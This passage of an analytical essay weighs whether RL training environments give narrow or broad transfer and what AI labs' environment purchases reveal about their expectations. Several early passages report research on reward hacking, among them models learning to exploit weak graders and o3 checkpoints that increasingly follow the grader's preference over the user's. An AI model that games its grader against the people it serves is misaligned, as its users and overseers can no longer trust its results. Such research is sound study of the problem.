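| 10 | 10 | 53 |
| 100 | 1 | 125 |

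The trick stays 100 times as common as the general habit when the lab trains on one environment, but the habit becomes by far the more common of the two when the lab spreads the same amount of computing over ten. This model is much cruder than Apollo's, and it assumes that the habit carries over perfectly from one environment to the next. If the habit carried over only a little, variety would favour it much less.

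Training on varied environments should favour habits that work in many of them. One such habit is checking the work before handing it in, which plausibly explains the extra turns that Surge's model learned to take. Another is studying the grader. When a grader misses errors, a model gets no credit for checking its work and can get full marks with less effort by studying the grader. A lab that buys a thousand varied environments with weak graders could therefore train a model to exploit graders on other tasks too. An environment's resistance to reward hacking can thus affect how a model behaves outside that environment.

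*Physics of RL*, an earlier paper on a toy model, reports a similar result and treats it as a hypothesis about real training. In the model, reward-seeking can start very rare and still take over if training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs. The boundary between the cases where it takes over and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

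Some evidence suggests that reward-seeking grows in a frontier model during RL. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Apollo and OpenAI took four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of an RL run without safety training. They used artificial documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and that somebody else, such as the user, wanted another. When they tested whose preference each version followed, the later versions followed the grader's more. Apollo Research also reports a larger effect in the open model gpt-oss-120b after deliberately training it to reward-hack. The model's average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33% to 86%.

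These experiments support the idea that RL can make a model seek reward. They don't test the prediction about variety, because the later versions of o3 had received more RL but not necessarily more varied RL. Testing it would take two training runs of equal length, one with a few environments and one with many.

Good behaviour might spread in the same way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI built a training set of realistic situations that call for truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk, in fields such as health, science and education. They ask whether RL on these situations makes a model behave better in fields outside the training set.

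### How far the gains reach

On the scale of distances from one pivot table to another occupation, the results look like this:

| Training | Most distant test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RL on 1,000 customer-support tasks at one shop | Work in other occupations, such as running servers | Gain |
| RL in 1,827 generated environments | Unfamiliar tools and services | Gain |
| RL in 1,000 generated environments | Unfamiliar tools | Gain |
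| RL on code and search | Unfamiliar tools and services | No gain |
| RL on mathematics problems | Other subjects | Small loss |
| RL on a box-pushing puzzle | Simulated science experiments | More transfer than from household chores |
| SFT on work in 6,800 generated environments | Real online services | Gain |
| SFT in simulated environments, then specialization | Tool-use benchmarks, perhaps close to the training | Strong scores |

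Only the customer-support result clearly shows transfer to other occupations, and it comes from one model trained by a company that sells the environment. Most of the other gains are on tasks that differ from the training about as much as one office program differs from another. Even the tests least like the training have a lot in common with it, since the model still calls tools, reads the results and follows explicit requirements. A model could improve at all of this without getting better at deciding which of two projects to drop.

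These results don't settle whether a frontier lab would get the same results. Model size is one reason for doubt, though less so for GLM 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which are large. The GPT-2 experiments suggested that bigger models benefit more from varied training. If that also holds for RL, results from small open models understate the transfer that Anthropic or OpenAI would get from the same environments.

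But frontier models may gain less from the habits that carried over. GLM 4.6 started at 18.8% on Toolathlon, while *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists 38.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If much of Claude's lead came from persistence and careful tool use, another environment that taught persistence would add little. On this point, the open-model results would overstate what a frontier lab gets from its next purchase.

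Surge's own tests suggest that frontier models hadn't fully acquired these habits by early 2026. When GPT-5.2 had to find every November order for a product, it limited its search to ten results, received exactly ten, the earliest from November 18, and treated the list as complete. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested on Surge's newer and larger set of Corecraft tasks, passed 30.8% of them. These models came from labs that had been buying environments for at least a year, so whatever they learned from them hadn't made them reliable at support work for a computer shop. But the scoring was strict, and a model that missed one of several criteria failed the whole task.

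In the open experiments, the model also usually starts with little or no practice of this kind. Such experiments can't show how much another environment adds to a model that has already trained in a great many, which is what a frontier lab wants to know.

A result about reward-seeking in one kind of model may not carry over to another. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish versions from before and after RL, but did not find the effect. Olmo may have had too little RL, or too narrow a range of tasks, for reward-seeking to develop, or some detail of the replication may have differed. For the same reasons, finding no transfer in a small open model after a short run in a few environments would not rule out a lot of transfer in a frontier model after a long run in thousands.

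Training at frontier labs is more likely to reproduce the direction of these results than their size. It would be surprising if practice with varied tools helped DeepSeek's model use unfamiliar ones but did nothing for OpenAI's. But GLM 4.6's seven-point gain on Toolathlon can't be used to predict how many points GPT-6.2 Astra would gain from the same thousand tasks.

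## What the choice of environments says about the buyers' expectations

A frontier lab can test how far its training transfers to other tasks, and the results probably affect what it orders next. The mix of environments that labs buy, and how it changes, might therefore reveal expectations that total spending doesn't.

### How much one observation is worth

Suppose heavy spending would be 90% likely if labs expected narrow transfer and 80% likely if they expected broad transfer. Someone who thought the two expectations equally likely, and then learned of the spending, should put the chance that labs expected narrow transfer at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. The chance rises only slightly from 50% because the likelihood ratio, the first probability divided by the second, is only 1.125. If heavy spending were just 20% likely when labs expected broad transfer, the ratio would be 4.5 and the chance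 would rise to 82%.

Five weak but independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would together raise the chance from 50% to 64%. But few facts about the labs' purchases are independent. If customers want agents that can do office work, labs will order both more office software and longer jobs, and treating those as separate evidence would count customer demand twice.

Most of what outsiders know about buyers' requests comes from Barber and Denain's interviews. The interviewees described what labs ask for much more often than they explained why, so outsiders largely have to infer the labs' reasons.

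### From mathematics to office work

A researcher at a neolab told Barber and Denain that the effort started with code and mathematics, which is why tasks in those fields are the most plentiful. One founder expected office work to "explode" in 2026. Yunzhong He, a post-training researcher at Scale AI, gives a more detailed sequence in 钛媒体's October 2026 interview *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷*. Labs began with mathematics, then bought rubrics for written answers in fields such as medicine and finance. In 2026 they concentrated on coding, then moved towards office work in which an agent must use tools.

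Labs mostly bought environments first for work that is easy to grade and simulate, then for harder work. They would have started with the easy fields whatever they believed about transfer, so the order is very weak evidence of their beliefs, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Yiyou Sun, a Berkeley researcher in the same interview, thinks coding advanced quickly because it had many benchmarks with clear right answers. His view fits the benchmark explanation slightly better than the others.

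The reason buyers moved on from mathematics would be more informative, but the founder who said that mathematics tasks transfer less well did not say whether that was why buyers left. If it was, they were looking for tasks that transfer. But o1 was already good at competition mathematics, so models may have had little left to learn from ordinary problems.

Brendan Foody of Mercor says copies of office applications became popular in 2025 because models were held back by how poorly they used the tools on people's computers. He was speaking in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a talk to companies that train their own models. He thinks anything users will ask of a model has to be in its training too, and he describes the labs' problem as covering the "full distribution" of programs and tasks in the economy. This is close to the narrow view, though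 Foody has a commercial interest in it because he sells that coverage.

Kourabi and Patel report that labs want more breadth as well as more tasks, and that spending on photography, music and design had picked up. These purchases count a little against the idea that labs are only trying to attract high-paying customers, although plenty of ordinary chatbot users want help with music or photographs. A lab that bought purely for variety would have reason to order environments that no customer would pay for, such as invented board games or obsolete programs. Neither the interviewees nor Kourabi and Patel describe such orders.

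The clearest statement of a motive concerns benchmarks. Asked how Mercor prices its data, Foody said that customers want to be at the frontier on a given leaderboard. Mercor bases the price on what that is worth to them and how many tasks it thinks will get them there. Foody would be much more likely to say this if benchmarks drove many orders than if they drove few. But a leaderboard can also be a convenient way to specify an ability that the buyer wants for other reasons, and Foody was talking about all his customers, not just the frontier labs.

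### Related tasks at every level of difficulty

The neolab researcher wanted tasks to be "similar to each other", which is what a buyer should want if practice helps only with closely related tasks. A buyer that expected variety to produce general skill would be more likely to ask for tasks with less in common. But even if a lab with narrow expectations were twice as likely to make this request, it would be evidence about only one neolab. The larger labs that Kourabi and Patel describe want breadth, and they can afford to buy many groups of related tasks.

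Several interviewees also wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Foody's rule of thumb is that a model should solve a good task once or twice in 16 tries. These requests follow from how GRPO works, so every lab that uses GRPO or a similar method will make them.

One person described an ideal mix in which the model solves some tasks 30% of the time, some 5% and some 0%, with the 0% tasks becoming learnable after some training. The model can't learn from a task while it always fails it, so if it starts to succeed, the improvement must have come from training on other tasks. A buyer who wants such tasks is therefore relying on transfer, at least from easier tasks to harder ones of a similar kind.

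A lab might also drop a task from the same mix once a model solves it about 70% of the time, and move on to harder ones, even though the model can still learn from it. At that success rate, only about 6% of groups of eight attempts all get the same score. In the simplest version of GRPO, the average absolute advantage is more than four times as large at a 70% success rate as at 5%.

A customer who needs invoices processed wants a success rate near 100%. If practice on other tasks didn't help with invoices, a lab that cared about them would have to keep training on them to reach that rate. Dropping the task earlier makes more sense if the lab expects harder tasks to teach the rest. This is evidence that the lab expects some transfer, but practice on harder pivot tables may help with easier ones even when transfer is narrow. A lab could also stop because the remaining failures come from a faulty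 grader, or because it would rather use the computing power elsewhere.

### Exclusive rights, longer jobs and imitation

The large premium for exclusive rights is hard to reconcile with the idea that labs buy environments as cheap insurance. A lab that only wanted to protect its model against a weakness could get the same protection from the non-exclusive copy. Paying several times as much makes sense if the lab wants to keep a skill, narrow or general, from its rivals.

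Kourabi and Patel write that Anthropic is often the first customer of new environment companies, gives them exclusive contracts and sometimes advises them on building the environments. A startup with only one customer sells exclusively to it by default, so some of the apparent preference for secrecy may only reflect how new these companies are.

Anthropic may use many vendors to vary its training environments as well as to push prices down. According to the outline in Web Directions' *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook*, Kyle Corbitt of the cloud company CoreWeave says labs prefer a range of vendors to avoid correlated signals. If one vendor built every environment, a model could learn that vendor's habits, such as how its graders assess an answer, instead of how to do the job. A lab that worries about this wants skills to transfer beyond the simulation and doubts that they will do so automatically.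 Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic also requires vendors to use particular sandbox frameworks in most domains, which makes the environments easier to run but more alike.

Interviewees agreed that labs were increasingly ordering longer tasks. One founder described complete tasks in which an agent works through several browser tabs before submitting something. Foody says that agents mostly don't train on tasks that take more than ten hours, and that vendors need to start building tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours.

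If skill at short tasks carried over completely to long ones, labs wouldn't need environments with long tasks, so these orders are slight evidence that the buyers expect narrow transfer. But broad transfer would also make labs run out of useful short tasks sooner, and customers want longer jobs done anyway, so the likelihood ratio again seems close to 1.

Purchases of long jobs are harder to explain as cheap insurance. In one example, Foody prices an expert's time at $150 an hour. If an expert had to work through a 1,000-hour job once to build and check the task, the time alone would cost $150,000. A lab would be unlikely to spend $150 million on a thousand such tasks just in case it needed them. In the earlier illustration of total spending, a very expensive environment was worth buying only if it improved the model at many kinds of work. Large orders at $150,000 a task would therefore suggest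 that a lab expects broad transfer, unless each job is extremely valuable by itself.

Buyers have also asked for environments where an agent talks to a user over several turns. Foody wants to add simulated co-workers. Most people tell him that 60% or 70% of their work involves other people, but he guesses that 1% of tests measure how well models deal with people. A lab would have a strong reason to order such environments if it wanted to serve customers, but little reason if it cared only about benchmark scores.

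Weaker labs use more of their purchases for SFT than stronger labs do, but this is almost no evidence of how far they expect RL to transfer. They are buying what they can afford and use. Large-scale RL is hard to set up, and Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen team used only about 5% as much computing for post-training as for pretraining. Foody says neolabs also tend to buy ready-made data that Mercor sells to several customers.

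### Buying again

In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, a policy essay that argues for restricting sales to Chinese developers, Dagher (2026) writes that labs "don't order just once". They run experiments, find out what a model still can't do, and return for new simulated workplaces or better graders. Foody says that certain frontier labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. That is about twice the total number of coding tasks DeepSeek used for V3.2.

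Foody mentions $2,000 as a price that a customer might pay for a legal task. At that price, 50,000 tasks a month would cost $100 million, which is 60% of Mercor's monthly revenue at its annual rate of $2 billion. Either most tasks cost much less (he gives a range of $50 to $10,000) or few customers buy on this scale. Many of the tasks may also be variants of one another. ryan_greenblatt expected makers to produce environments in batches, getting many similar ones from one piece of work.

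Labs still buy environments in fields where their models are already good. Coding was among the first fields they trained on, and Kourabi and Patel still found coding environments in the highest demand in January 2026. They believed some buyers were acquiring failed startups just to turn the startups' private code into environments. But a founder told Barber and Denain that coding tasks had moved from making a set of tests pass to reproducing how an engineer works, with a code host, an issue tracker and an editor. According to Scale AI's He, demand for text rubrics has shrunk somewhat but is still large, partly because labs are at different levels.

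Labs have little reason to keep buying tasks that their models have mastered. In *Don't build an RL environment startup*, andersonbcdefg argues that an environment's value falls towards zero once models have the skill it teaches, because the models can then supply cheap data themselves. Corbitt makes a similar point in Cognitive Revolution's *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook*, saying that wherever models have matched people at a task, they have almost immediately become much cheaper per task as well.

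Repeat orders are often more plausibly a sign that earlier training carried over to other tasks than a sign that it didn't. Suppose a lab owns 10,000 spreadsheet tasks, each of which its model solves 30% of the time, and trains the model on 2,000 of them until it solves those 70% of the time. If nothing carries over, the other 8,000 are as useful as before and the lab doesn't need to order more. If the training carries over completely, the model's success rate on the remaining tasks also rises to 70%, and the lab has to buy harder ones.

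The difficulty of the first tasks a lab chooses for a new program is a better clue to how much transfer it expects. If transfer is narrow, the lab has to start each program with easy tasks, such as finding a customer's record, whereas broad transfer lets it start with difficult work because the model already has the basic skills from other programs. andersonbcdefg predicted that if RL generalized at all, clicking on websites would soon not be enough, and sellers would have to offer something like a realistic simulator of heart surgery.

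Vendors have moved from selling copies of single websites to selling whole simulated companies. If this shift were 70% likely when buyers expect broad transfer and 50% likely when they expect narrow transfer, it would raise the probability that they expect broad transfer from 50% to 58%. The shift would be stronger evidence if labs had also stopped ordering easy tasks for unfamiliar programs, but whether they have isn't publicly known.

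No lab or vendor appears to have published how many environments successive models needed to learn a comparable new skill. Mercor probably has useful figures, since it estimates how many tasks a customer will need to reach its goal. If those estimates have fallen for goals of similar difficulty, that would be good evidence of broad transfer.

Foody reports that training the open model GLM 4.7 on one package of 1,800 professional tasks, with about $500,000 of computing, raised its success rate on corporate law from 4.7% to 26.6%. He says the gains carried over very well to GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations, and to another of Mercor's own tests, but were small on some other benchmarks. Mercor is repeating many of these runs with the newer Kimi K3. That will show how much a stronger model learns from the same tasks, but not how many tasks it needs to learn a new skill.

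The package is also a poor example of environments being cheap compared with computing. At $2,000 each, the 1,800 tasks would cost $3.6 million, seven times as much as the computing. A frontier lab would narrow the gap by using the tasks more than once and training larger models on them.

### Should better environments speed up progress?

If variety eventually produces general skill, as Mechanize predicted with its comparison to GPT-3, one might expect a sudden jump in ability when labs have bought enough good environments. In his 2025 post, ryan_greenblatt argued that such a jump was unlikely. The trend he had in mind is the growing length of the software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a person. His argument has three main steps:

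1. Better environments probably caused a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025.
2. The trend already includes the effect of many such advances, each of which can look enormous to the people working on it.
3. Further improvements in environments will therefore help to keep progress on trend, and are unlikely to push it far above.

He considered the objection that labs had barely begun to buy good environments. Even so, he answered, the extra effort would come from other projects that were nearly as useful, so the net gain would be modest. He thought breakthroughs were possible but rare, and counted perhaps two in the previous 20 years that clearly broke the trend, deep learning at a large scale and generative pretraining.

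Two people who replied to ryan_greenblatt disagreed about how variety affects the trend. One thought the trend probably already included the growing breadth of environments. The other expected a leap once somebody assembled a huge, varied set of tasks, such as 150,000 computer games with a record of whether the model won.

The second step matters most for judging what labs expect. If progress depends on a steady supply of better environments, a lab has to keep buying them just to stay on trend, so its orders can grow every year without its beliefs about transfer changing. Similarly, the argument about moving effort between projects implies that an extra $100 million for environments shows only that the lab thought they would help somewhat more than the next best use of the money.

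Later events don't settle whether he was right about environments. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 looks like the kind of leap the second reader predicted, but it is one benchmark and its cause is unclear. Models also improved quickly enough during the year for Patel to bring his forecasts forward. But the labs greatly increased their computing power at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from environments.

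Smooth progress wouldn't refute Amodei either, since he predicted no sudden jump.

### Whose expectations?

All this reasoning assumes that orders reflect what a lab believes, and not only what its procurement staff expected or what was easy to buy before the end of a quarter. The assumption seems reasonable for the American labs. Wing VC writes that labs choose vendors for their effect on research and pay little attention to procurement formalities, and researchers drive Google DeepMind's purchases.

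The objection that budget holders may not understand transfer may be stronger in China. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an account of the data industry there, recommends giving researchers control of data budgets, which suggests that other staff often control them now. But it also reports that buyers run ablations on each vendor's data, training with and without it to see whether it helps, and permanently drop vendors whose data doesn't. Even a budget holder who knew nothing about transfer would have to respond to those results.

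An ablation only measures what the lab decides to test. If a lab judges spreadsheet data by spreadsheet scores, it will keep data that teaches a narrow skill and may discard data whose benefits appear elsewhere. Dividing a lab into teams can have the same effect. Suppose a spreadsheet team can spend $1 million on either specialized or more general tasks. The specialized tasks would add $3 million of value to its own product, while the general ones would add $1.5 million to its own product and $4 million to other teams' products. The general tasks are better for the lab, but a team that gets credit only for spreadsheets will buy the specialized ones. The lab would then appear to expect narrow transfer, even if everyone there expected broad transfer.

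People who have worked at frontier labs also describe transfer differently. Amodei says Anthropic already sees substantial generalization. Ashvin Nair, who moved from OpenAI to Cursor, discussed in an interview the "peaky" way RL generalizes and the need to bring economically useful tasks into training, according to the outline in Web Directions' *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*. Either view could lead a lab to buy much the same environments.

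Even a correct account of what labs expect wouldn't show how far training transfers. Labs have better evidence than outsiders, but they can be wrong. They may test new data on small models, which could show less transfer than large ones would, as the GPT-2 results suggest. ryan_greenblatt thinks labs also make mistakes constantly in their largest training runs, because they keep moving to bigger clusters and get only one or a few attempts at each new scale. A lab could easily mistake the result of a faulty run for a limit on transfer.

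This weakens the evidence further. Suppose labs' expectations about transfer are right 80% of the time, whether they expect it to be narrow or broad. In the opening example, heavy spending raised the chance that labs expect narrow transfer from 50% to 53%. The chance that transfer really is narrow would rise only to about 52%.

### The observations side by side

The ratings are rough judgments of how well each explanation predicts what buyers do. A row with the same rating for every explanation gives no reason to prefer one over another.

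| What buyers do | They expect narrow transfer | They want variety for broad transfer | They buy cheap insurance | They aim at benchmarks and customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move from mathematics to code to office work | Well | Well | Well | Well |
| Buy data for music, photography and design | Well | Well | Well | Partly |
| Set goals on leaderboards (Foody's account) | Partly | Poorly | Partly | Well |
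| Ask for tasks that share skills (one researcher) | Well | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Ask for a smooth range of difficulty | Well | Well | Well | Well |
| Drop tasks at a pass rate of about 70% (one person) | Partly | Well | Partly | Partly |
| Pay extra for exclusive rights | Well | Well | Poorly | Well |
| Order longer jobs | Well | Well | Poorly | Well |
| Order conversations with users | Well | Well | Partly | Customers well, benchmarks poorly |
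| Use environments for SFT (weaker labs) | Well | Well | Well | Well |
| Reorder harder tasks in fields where models do well | Well | Well | Poorly | Well |
| Move from single websites to simulated companies | Partly | Well | Partly | Well |
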